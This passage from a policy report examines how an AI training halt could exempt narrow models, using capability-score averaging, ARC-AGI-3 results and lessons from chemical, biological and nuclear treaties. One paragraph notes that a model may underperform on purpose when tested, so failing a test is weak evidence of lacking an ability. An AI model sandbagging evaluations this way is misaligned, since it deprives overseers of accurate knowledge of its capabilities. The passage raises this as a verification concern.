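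The choice of rule can decide whether training is covered. In an invented example, a specialist model scores 100 in one field and 20 in three others, while a generalist scores 40 in all four.

| Rule | Specialist (100, 20, 20, 20) | Generalist (40, 40, 40, 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 40 | 40 |
| Geometric mean | 30 | 40 |
| Harmonic mean | 25 | 40 |
| Fields with 35 or more | 1 | 4 |

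The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by four, so the specialist's one great strength makes up for three weaknesses. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fourth root:

(100 × 20 × 20 × 20)^(1/4) ≈ 30

The harmonic mean, which divides four by the sum of the reciprocals, punishes low scores even more:

4 / (1/100 + 1/20 + 1/20 + 1/20) = 25

If a treaty covered every model with an average score of 35 or more, it would cover both models under the arithmetic mean but only the generalist under either of the other two averages. A protein model resembles the specialist, so the arithmetic mean is a poor choice for a drafter who wants to exempt it.

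Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied these averages to the profile of GPT-5. The arithmetic mean was 58 (a point above the original total), the geometric mean 16 and the harmonic mean 0, which is also what a chess program would score. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. The 16 is therefore somewhat arbitrary, because a different tiny number would have given a different result. Fourati prefers to average over the whole range of rules from arithmetic to harmonic, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24. A treaty that used a strict average would have to say how to treat a model that scores zero in one area.

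Burden and colleagues chose four fields from a list of fourteen with the EU's legal definition in mind: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. For each field, they sort questions by difficulty and find the level at which the model succeeds half the time. An authority could then set a minimum average level across the fields, or require a pass in, say, three of the four.

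Among the fifteen models Burden and colleagues tested, the type of average made almost no difference, at most 0.14 when scores ran from 0.57 to 5.33. But all fifteen were language models and none had a profile like the specialist's, so this is limited evidence that the type of average doesn't matter. The position of the line mattered far more. Four of the fifteen count as general-purpose at 4.0, and eight do at 3.5. Burden and colleagues think a line around 4.0 matches most people's intuition, and they give GPT-4o as an example of a model it includes. But GPT-4o averages 3.90 in their own results, so a line at 4.0 would exclude it, along with the largest Llama, though few people would call either a domain model.

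Rules that count passes are also easy to game when scores are close to the pass mark. If the developer of the generalist in the example holds two of its four scores down to 34, the model passes in only two fields, and a three-out-of-four rule no longer covers it. Its arithmetic mean is still 37, so a rule with a threshold of 35 for the average would cover it.

A more serious gap is that a breadth rule allows dangerous specialist models. If the first model's score of 100 is in AI research, the rule permits its training, even though the model might be able to help design its successor. A halt that uses a breadth rule to exempt protein and weather models therefore also needs separate limits on a few named abilities, which apply however narrow the model is otherwise.

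All of these scores depend on choices made by the people who design the tests. The theory behind the human tests is old and well supported, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the people who adapt it to AI still choose the tasks, the weights and the pass mark, and should disclose how they made those choices. If a treaty used such a score, their choices would determine which companies may train.

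### Models that can't sit the test

xTrimoPGLM-100B can't read a question, and GraphCast can't write an answer. Burden and colleagues deal with such models before any testing, by excluding every model that can't take instructions for flexible tasks. This suits a halt very well, since inspectors can often apply it to a design before training begins. It has a soft edge, though. Instructions need not be in words, and a few worked examples count too, so officials would have to decide whether a DNA model that continues whatever sequence a researcher gives it is taking instructions.

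A test with a fixed list of fields can also understate how capable a dangerous model is. GPT-4 scored zero for vision and hearing, which make up a fifth of the total in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. A text-only model therefore can't score above 80%, however good it is at programming and mathematics. A developer who needed a low score could leave out image and audio input. Burden and colleagues avoid this by testing a model in whichever medium suits it best.

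Human baselines become impractical to measure at the top of the scale. Burden and colleagues suggest defining level 3 as tasks that one person in a thousand can do, level 4 as tasks that one in ten thousand can do, and so on. Testers would need about 100,000 volunteers to confirm that a question belonged at level 5, so they would have to extrapolate from easier questions. A ban on superintelligence depends on this part of the scale, where few or no people succeed.

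Developers today have a reason to raise their models' scores on capability tests, and some train on questions close to those in the test. Testers can respond by rewording the questions. Under a halt, developers would want low scores instead. A model may underperform when tested, so failing a test is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

### ARC-AGI-3

The score also depends on the tools and software around the model, and a test that separates models well now may be useless a few months later. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows both problems. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced it in March, in *ARC-AGI-3*, as a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and neither language nor outside knowledge helps. People could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

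| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models | Under 1% | No figure |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | No figure |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses a long history instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that these changes had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. The November score of 100% is on ARC Prize's results page, and Mowshowitz quotes the 70.3% in *Astra 6.2's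 Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The scores for September's model, GPT-6 Astra, show how much the test setup could matter in law. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, and at least 96.7% with the adapted setup. Under a treaty that banned models scoring above 50%, GPT-6 Astra would have been lawful at three of the six standard settings and illegal at the other three.

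A standard setup makes sense for a leaderboard because it treats companies fairly. Inspectors enforcing a halt need to know the best performance anyone could get from a model, so they should use the best setup available. But the developer may be the only one who knows what that setup is, and someone may invent a better one after the inspection.

The same 50% limit would have given poor early warning. GPT-5.6 Sol was more than 40 points below it in July, and eight weeks later OpenAI's next model was past it, even in the standard setup. It is also unclear what passing the limit would have meant. ARC Prize does not consider GPT-6 Astra to be AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of the real world. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline. Because entries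 are built for the contest, a high score there is doubtful evidence of general ability.

Once the best models score 100% on a test, it can't show whether a new model is stronger. ARC Prize plans harder successors, but the parties to a treaty would have to agree on a new threshold for each test they adopted. One study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* combines scores from several benchmarks and sets the threshold by a reference model that the authorities choose. A halt agreement could do the same by naming a model that existed on the day of signing and forbidding new ones that beat it. Whenever a test became too easy, inspectors would run the named model on the replacement test and use its score as the new threshold. Such a rule would have made it possible to check whether a model was "more powerful than GPT-4", the phrase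 used in the 2023 letter.

This works only if the reference model does reasonably well on the new test. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3. If that score had been the legal limit, a new model could have exceeded it with a few lucky moves in a puzzle game.

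## How do the chemical and biological weapons treaties permit peaceful work?

A declared-purpose rule classifies work by its intended use rather than by test scores. Governments have applied such rules to chemicals and microbes for decades, because the same substance can be a factory's raw material or a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines its rule with declarations and inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a similarly worded rule but no inspectors.

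### The general purpose criterion

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. Toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients used to make them, count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This rule is called the general purpose criterion. The term is unrelated to general-purpose AI.

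Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention permits four kinds of purpose. The broadest covers industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work. Another covers work to protect people from toxic chemicals, such as testing gas masks. Armed forces may use toxic chemicals in ways that don't rely on poisoning anyone, for example as rocket fuel. The last is law enforcement, including riot control.

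The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals by default, as the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders explains in The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* Its drafters had to list only the acceptable uses and didn't need to define the weapons. Because the treaty defines a toxic chemical by its effects, it covers substances that nobody had invented when governments signed it.

When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, it was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals, but it was still a chemical weapon under the treaty. According to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), governments first amended the lists in 2019, adding three families of chemicals and one individual chemical. If the treaty had banned only listed chemicals, Novichok agents would have been legal for its first 22 years.

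The clause on types and quantities addresses a different problem, that inspectors can't observe intentions. A laboratory might say that it keeps the nerve agent sarin to test gas masks. Such tests need only small amounts, so a stock of 500 kilograms would contradict the claim, whatever the director intended. The type of chemical can also contradict a claim, since a laboratory researching antidotes to nerve agents has no reason to hold mustard gas. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this requirement the "Principle of Consistency".

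A stock that is too large for its stated purpose breaks the rule, but a stock that passes this check may still belong to someone with bad intentions. A few grams of nerve agent are consistent with medical research but also enough for an assassination. The check also depends on knowing how much the stated purpose requires, which is easier to work out for a factory than for a secret police operation.

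### Lists, thresholds and the one-tonne limit

Inspectors can't visit every place that holds a toxic chemical. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* therefore sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules, which determine what countries must declare and what inspectors check. The annex states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons.

| Schedule | Chemicals | Declaration starts at (per year) | Inspection starts at (per year) |
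|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons agents and close relatives, with little or no peaceful use | 100 g, or any amount for protective work | Any declared facility |
| 2 | Dangerous chemicals that industry does not make in large quantities | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry may make in large quantities | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

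The Chemical Weapons Convention's strictest rules cover Schedule 1 chemicals. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets a country use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, which excludes ordinary industrial use. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total and acquire no more than one tonne a year.

A country that makes these chemicals must make most of them at a single small facility. No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 litres, the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres, and the production lines may not run continuously. Inspectors can check these limits by examining the equipment, even when it is idle. The country must describe a new facility to the OPCW at least 180 days before the facility starts operating.

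The OPCW notes that milligrams of the nerve agent VX can kill. At 10 milligrams a dose, a one-tonne national stock would still contain 100 million doses. Limiting the total therefore doesn't make a stock safe by itself, and the treaty also restricts where people may make the chemicals and what they may use them for.

Some production may take place at other facilities, up to 10 kilograms a year at each. Inspectors there must check that the quantities are consistent with the needs of the declared purpose and that nobody has diverted the chemical. At the main facility, their stated aim is to check that the declared quantities are correct and, in particular, that the total stays within one tonne. Governments thus chose a fixed limit over a judgement about need at the site where most of the material is.

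Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine are exempt from declaration and inspection. Even so, the rules have hindered harmless work. Saxitoxin, a poison found in some shellfish, is on Schedule 1, and medical laboratories use tiny amounts of it in diagnostic tests. Any transfer of it between countries originally required 30 days' notice. Governments later changed the rule so that medical transfers of 5 milligrams or less need notice only by the time of the transfer.

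The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals. A site must generally declare itself if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year, or more than 30 tonnes of a single chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. According to UK government guidance (2016), such plants are relevant to the treaty because they are versatile. The declaration depends on what the equipment could make as well as what it makes now.

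### Phosgene under both layers

Phosgene was a chemical weapon in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. It is on Schedule 3, according to the *Threshold List of Chemicals under Schedule-3* from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. Suppose a plant makes 5,000 tonnes of phosgene a year and turns all of it into polycarbonate, a clear, hard plastic.

The general purpose criterion applies first. Phosgene is toxic, so it counts as a weapon unless the plant has a permitted purpose, and making plastic is one. Phosgene is a normal ingredient of polycarbonate, so the type fits. The quantity is a matter of chemistry. Each repeating unit of the plastic has a relative mass of about 254 and takes one molecule of phosgene, with a relative mass of 99. If nothing is wasted, the plant should produce:

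5,000 × 254 / 99 ≈ 12,800 tonnes of polycarbonate

If the plant produced only 9,000 tonnes of plastic, that would account for about 3,500 tonnes of phosgene and leave 1,500 unexplained. Factories always lose some material, but the owner would have to explain a loss of 30%. An inspector can do this calculation without knowing the owner's intentions.

The second layer is less thorough than this calculation suggests. The plant produces more than 30 tonnes, so the country must declare it and state what the phosgene is for. However, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the quantity of a Schedule 3 chemical to be given only as a range. Both 3,500 and 5,000 tonnes fall in the range from 1,000 to 10,000, so the declaration would not reveal the missing phosgene.

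The plant's output is also above 200 tonnes, so inspectors may visit. They must give 120 hours' notice, and they need the country's agreement to stay longer than 24 hours or to see records. They mainly check that the plant's activities match its declaration and that it isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals. They could do the phosgene calculation only if the country let them see the production figures.

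Inspectors can do more at plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals than at those that handle Schedule 3 chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets them inspect a Schedule 2 plant for up to 96 hours after 48 hours' notice, and requires access to records, as appropriate, to provide assurance that nobody has diverted the chemical. The treaty thus checks a declared purpose less closely where industry uses the chemical in larger quantities.

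Visits to Schedule 3 sites are also rare. Each year, a country can receive at most three inspections plus 5% of the number of its declared sites, capped at 20. Schedule 3 plants and plants making unlisted chemicals share this limit. A country with 200 such sites would get at most 13 inspections a year, or about one per site every 15 years. Inspectors choose the sites partly at random, so the owner of our phosgene plant can't know which year they will come.

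A plant making 20 tonnes of phosgene would not have to declare it, but the phosgene would still be a chemical weapon if the owner meant to gas someone with it, because the criterion has no minimum quantity.

Chlorine, also a weapon in the First World War, is a more extreme case because it is on none of the schedules. Zanders puts world production at more than 55 million tonnes a year, which made inspection unworkable, and says no negotiator expected anyone to choose chlorine as a weapon again. OPCW (2022) investigators nevertheless found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used an industrial chlorine cylinder as a weapon in Kafr Zeita, Syria, on 1 October 2016. Under the criterion, the attack was a clear violation even though chlorine was unlisted, but inspectors had no routine check that could have given a warning.

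### The law-enforcement exemption

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it. Tear gas is a riot control agent, meaning a chemical that is not on the treaty's lists and whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure. Countries must declare which of these agents they hold. Article II permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", and the word "including" suggests that police may also use other chemicals for other tasks.

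Before the treaty took effect, *New Technologies and the Loophole in the Convention* warned that countries might seriously damage it by acting on different readings of the clause, even in good faith. The International Committee of the Red Cross later pointed out that the text doesn't specify which toxic chemicals police may use as weapons, or in what quantities. The committee added that governments had failed to clarify the matter at two review conferences, according to Arms Control Law's *Incapacitating Chemicals and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2012).

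By then Russia had used the exemption. On 23 October 2002, more than 40 Chechen separatists took over 900 people hostage in a Moscow theatre, which they filled with explosives. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011) describes what followed. Early on 26 October, security forces pumped a narcotic gas through the ventilation system, waited until most of the hostage-takers were unconscious, and stormed the building. More than 730 hostages got out alive, but about 125 died after breathing the gas.

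The Russian health minister, Yuri Shevchenko, said that the gas was based on fentanyl, a powerful anaesthetic, and that the troops had used nothing the Convention prohibited. The government kept the formula secret, even from its own courts. *Analysis of Clothing and Urine from Moscow Theatre Siege Casualties* (Riches, Read and colleagues, 2012) reported traces of two relatives of fentanyl, carfentanil and remifentanil, on a British survivor's shirt, and a breakdown product, probably of carfentanil, in another survivor's urine.

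*The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons* reports that Russian authorities argued the compounds were not prohibited because they were not lethal. But the treaty's definition of a toxic chemical includes those that cause "temporary incapacitation", so a gas that only puts people to sleep still needs a permitted purpose. Russia's better defence was that ending a siege is law enforcement, and nothing in Article II plainly rules that out.

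The clause on quantities did not help here, because a hostage rescue has no standard like the one for phosgene, where an inspector can compare the amount used with the amount of plastic produced. The Russian government told the court that it had based the dose on an "average person's reaction". The judges said they could not assess the dose. They applied human rights law rather than the chemical treaty, and found the use of gas proportionate because it left the hostages a high chance of survival. They were much more critical of how the authorities had planned the medical care.

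Fidler (2005) notes that the Moscow siege drew attention to how the treaty regulates incapacitating chemicals in law enforcement. One suggestion was to require countries to declare such chemicals in advance. An editorial in the Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2002) discussed what this might achieve and warned that secrecy about chemical weapons creates suspicion, which can revive other governments' interest in having them. With advance declaration, doctors in Moscow would also have known what they were treating.

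Law enforcement is a permitted purpose under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but member states did not decide until 1 December 2021 that spraying central nervous system-acting chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with it (OPCW, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*, 2021). Their scientific advisers had found that these drugs can have a very low safety margin when sprayed, because the aerosol spreads unevenly, people react to it differently, and police need it to work fast.

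The decision covers only aerosols, so it doesn't address a dart carrying the same drug, and OPCW (2021) stresses that it doesn't affect other permitted uses of the same chemicals. According to the US government's *Condition 10(C) Report*, the decision had 52 co-sponsors and passed by 85 votes to 10. The report attributes the effort partly to concern that Iran and Russia were pursuing such chemicals for offensive purposes.

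Russia voted against the decision. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told TASS that it contradicted the Convention and failed to say which chemicals it banned, though farming, medicine and other fields used about 10,000 such substances. The decision leaves the work of farmers and drug makers alone, so that concern is misplaced. Shulgin was right that it contains no list, but if it had listed carfentanil and remifentanil, a government could have switched to another relative of fentanyl. The general purpose criterion is meant to prevent that kind of evasion.

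### The same words without inspectors

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention has a very similar rule. It bans countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work is disease prevention, such as making vaccines. The rule covers agents of any origin, so it applies to microbes engineered in the future.

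The biological weapons treaty contains no schedules or thresholds. It doesn't require countries to declare their laboratories to an inspecting agency, and no one checks whether a laboratory's stocks match its stated purpose. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

The Soviet Union, along with the United States and Britain, kept the treaty's official documents. Within about two years of signing it in 1972, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that was officially civilian. Biopreparat made real medicines and vaccines, but it also developed weapons from anthrax, plague and other diseases, as part of a larger secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

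Its declared purpose was therefore partly true, which made it a better cover than a complete invention. A vaccine factory has good reason to own fermenters, grow dangerous microbes and hire people who know how to handle them. The production capacity would have been much harder to explain. By later estimates, the plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year, far more than any vaccine programme could use.

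Outsiders had one strong clue in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials doubted this, but the treaty gave them no right to visit the laboratory, and the official explanation did not change until President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged a military cause in 1992.

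The programme's civilian cover began to fail in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. British and American experts visited four of the network's sites in January 1991 under a special arrangement. The scale of the facilities and some of the equipment, such as chambers for testing explosions, convinced them that the work was not peaceful, though their hosts denied it. Russia agreed to further visits in 1992, but these stopped within a few years, and it never opened its military laboratories to the visitors.

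From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol to add inspections to the treaty. It would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept random visits and allow investigations on request. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets without catching determined cheats. The negotiations collapsed soon afterwards.

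The American objection had a technical basis. A few vials of bacteria can grow into a large stock within days, so a laboratory with a small, innocent inventory may be able to produce a weapon soon after inspectors leave. Inspections are better at exposing a plant the size of Stepnogorsk, because a country can't easily hide or explain that much production equipment. The protocol would probably have made another program like Biopreparat difficult to run, but done much less to hinder a small team.

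### How far the comparison goes

The two treaties look like a natural experiment because they have nearly the same purpose rule, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors. A leading member of the biological treaty ran an industrial weapons programme under a civilian name for well over a decade. Under the chemical treaty, OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction of more than 98% of declared chemical weapons by December 2021.

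That percentage excludes weapons that countries never declared. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013 and declared its programme, but inspectors doubted the declaration was complete. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that 20 of the 24 problems inspectors had identified since 2014 remained unresolved at the end of 2021. In 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces were responsible for several chemical attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) calls this the first time the organisation's staff had formally accused a member. Inspections exposed gaps in Syria's declaration and helped establish who was responsible for the attacks, but did not prevent them.

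The chemical treaty's most intrusive tool is the challenge inspection, which one member can request of another. A United Nations background paper (2024) lists these inspections among the OPCW's tasks, but no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. The treaty's record therefore comes from a weaker system than its text provides for.

Several other differences between the treaties make it hard to attribute their results to inspections. The biological treaty dates from the Cold War, when the Soviet Union generally refused foreign inspections. If the treaty had required them, the Soviet government might have stayed out and built the same weapons openly. Most of the chemical treaty's members joined after the Cold War, and many had no chemical weapons to give up. A country that plans to cheat may also prefer to sign a treaty without inspections.

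Quantity limits also suit chemical weapons better, because a military stockpile takes tonnes of ingredients from an industry that already keeps accounts. But microbes multiply, so the amount in a freezer is a poor guide to the amount a country could have next month. A biological treaty would probably have caught less even with an inspectorate as large as the chemical treaty's.

Known violations are also a biased sample. Historians know about Biopreparat because insiders talked and the Soviet state collapsed. A chemical weapons programme in a stable country could still be secret, which would make the chemical treaty's record look better than it is.

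The 1991 visits avoid some of these problems because they let us compare the same programme, under the same treaty, before and after outsiders could look inside. Biopreparat's civilian purpose had kept foreign governments uncertain for years, but within days of arriving the visitors could see that the buildings and equipment didn't match it. But the visitors already had Pasechnik's information about what to look for, which a routine inspector would have lacked.

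## How were peaceful exemptions in nuclear and missile treaties used and abused?

Uranium is easier to track than microbes because it doesn't multiply and a plant can weigh what comes in and goes out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, relies on this accounting to let countries pursue peaceful nuclear activities without building bombs. But its exemption for peaceful activities is so broad that a country can do most of the work needed for a bomb without breaking any rule.

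### A right with inspectors attached

Under Article II of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), members that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise never to make or acquire one. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. In return, Article III requires them to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Under these safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounts and inspections to check that nobody diverts the material to weapons.

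Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't mention particular technologies. Iran has long held that it includes a right to enrich uranium, and American governments have mostly denied this. The treaty sets no limit on enrichment or stockpile size, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention caps a country's holdings of the worst agents at one tonne. Nuclear safeguards also don't test whether the quantity of material fits a peaceful purpose, as the chemical treaty's general purpose criterion does. A country can therefore accumulate far more enriched uranium than its reactors need and remain in good standing, as long as inspectors can account for it.

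Inspectors had trouble with sites they didn't know about. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while the IAEA was regularly inspecting its declared material. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Iran signed its protocol in 2003, stopped applying it in 2006, applied it again under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped again in February 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026).

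### Most of the work comes early

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7% is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with around 5% uranium-235, and weapon designers prefer about 93%. Enrichment raises the share by removing uranium-238, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Each centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so a plant passes the gas through long chains of them. An operator who has made reactor fuel can enrich it further with the same kind of machine.

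NTI's *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) uses coins to explain the arithmetic of uranium enrichment. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. Removing 860 of the other atoms leaves 7 in 140, or 5%. Removing another 105 raises the share to 20%, and removing only 27 more raises it to roughly 90%.

The physicist Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, does the calculation properly. The amount of feed F needed for each kilogram of product P depends on the share of uranium-235 in the product (xp), in the feed (xf) and in the waste (xt):

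F / P = (xp − xt) / (xf − xt)

With 0.3% left in the waste, a kilogram of 93% uranium takes 232 kilograms of natural uranium, or 19.7 kilograms of 5% reactor fuel. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Making the 19.7 kilograms of fuel takes 143.6 SWU, and turning it into a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes another 58.0. The share of the work already done at the fuel stage is therefore:

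143.6 / (143.6 + 58.0) ≈ 71%

The table extends the method to other levels, with the same assumption about waste.

| Uranium-235 | Where this level comes up | SWU per kg, from natural uranium | Share of the work towards 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | Cap in the 2015 Iran deal | 4.7 | 64% |
| 5% | Fuel for most power reactors | 7.3 | 71% |
| 20% | Research reactors and some advanced designs | 39 | 90% |
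| 60% | Iran's highest level before the 2025 airstrikes | 127 | 97% |
| 93% | Weapon designers' preference | 202 | 100% |

The scale of uranium enrichment is a poor guide to its purpose, because power stations use much more uranium than bombs do. One large reactor needs about 146,000 separative work units (SWU) of enrichment a year, which takes some 2,900 modern centrifuges. By Holdren's figures, the same centrifuges could enrich enough uranium for 15 to 30 bombs a year, depending on the design.

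Unlike a stock of nerve agent, an enrichment plant can look suspicious because it is too small for its stated purpose. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran's centrifuges could perform an estimated 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. That was too little to fuel the country's only power reactor, at Bushehr, but enough for at least about six simple bombs. Russia was already supplying Bushehr's fuel. Iran could answer that a domestic fuel industry has to start small, and Holdren suspects a mixture of motives, including a weapons option, insurance against a Russian cut-off and plans for later reactors. If an inspector had found the plant too small for its declared purpose, Iran could have used that finding to argue for a bigger one.

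### A number inside the exemption

In July 2015 Iran, the United States and five other powers set numerical limits on peaceful uranium enrichment. Iran agreed to enrich no higher than 3.67% and to hold less than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. Both limits were to last 15 years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

The percentage cap alone would have left Iran free to do 64% of the work for any number of bombs, so the stockpile limit mattered at least as much. By weight, 300 kilograms of the gas contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. At 3.67%, even a perfect process with no waste could extract only:

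203 × 0.0367 / 0.93 ≈ 8 kg of 93% uranium

Holdren estimates that an efficient implosion bomb needs 20 to 25 kilograms. Iran would therefore have had to accumulate more uranium, in view of the inspectors, before it could make one. The inspectors could check both limits with scales and instruments, whatever they thought of Iran's intentions.

The cap also ruled out some legitimate work, such as making standard reactor fuel, which has more uranium-235 than the cap allowed. Before the deal, Iran had enriched uranium to 20%, officially to fuel a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes. Under the deal, it had to get that fuel from abroad. The loss was tolerable because other countries could sell the fuel. Similarly, a halt agreement that stopped a hospital from training its own model would be easier to defend if the hospital could buy an equivalent one.

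The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran argued that the remaining parties had not preserved the benefits it was promised, and began to exceed the limits in July 2019 by enriching uranium to 4.5%. It enriched to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April, according to the Arms Control Association's *Restoring the JCPOA's Nuclear Limits*. The numerical limit made the first breach obvious, and the IAEA confirmed it at once, but enforcement was up to governments that no longer agreed with each other.

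Before the airstrikes, Iran held an estimated 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Holdren calculates that another 1,500 separative work units (SWU) would have turned it into 283 kilograms enriched to 93%, enough for 11 to 14 bombs. At 60,000 SWU a year, this would have taken nine days, not counting the time to build the weapons.

The Congressional Research Service reported in October 2026 that the deal is effectively no longer in force. France, Germany and Britain triggered its "snapback" clause, which reimposed earlier UN sanctions on 27 September 2025. The resolutions behind those sanctions also prohibit all Iranian enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. China, Iran and Russia maintain that the three European governments had no standing to use the clause. If the European governments are right, the enrichment limit has gone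 from 3.67% to zero, but if China, Iran and Russia are right, Iran has no numerical limit and only the NPT's general obligations apply.

Inspectors can't verify much under either reading. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 and began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026, and Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 they still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

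Iran could also leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" behind the decision. A senior security official said Iran was undecided about staying, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). Two months later a spokesman promised that Iran would keep to the treaty for as long as it belonged to it, as Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reports. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, using plutonium from a reactor it had once presented as part of a peaceful programme. A country that leaves keeps the machines and skills it acquired under the exemption. The cap on Iran was meant to last 15 years but held for about three and a half, and Scher and colleagues think a halt on AI might have to last for decades.

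### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosives to dig canals and harbours and to release natural gas. In 1962, an American test called Sedan blew a crater about 100 metres deep in the Nevada desert. Soviet engineers later set off more than 100 nuclear explosions for civil purposes, some of them to seal burning gas wells.

Under Article V of the NPT, nuclear-armed members promised to provide peaceful nuclear explosions to the other members, charging as little as possible and nothing for research and development. Those other members could not build the devices themselves, because Article II forbids them to make nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". The drafters saw that a device for digging a harbour could also be used as a bomb. No country received an explosion under Article V.

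India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974 and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, on the understanding that India would use it for peaceful purposes. India claimed that the test was such a use. Canada had warned beforehand that it would not accept this interpretation, and it ended its nuclear cooperation with India. Supplier countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control exports. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, one of the scientists in charge, acknowledged that the device had been a bomb.

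The Indian government's claim that its test was peaceful was hard to disprove because a country learns much the same things from its first test of a weapon as from its first test of an excavation device. An inspector at the site could have measured the explosion without learning what India meant to do next.

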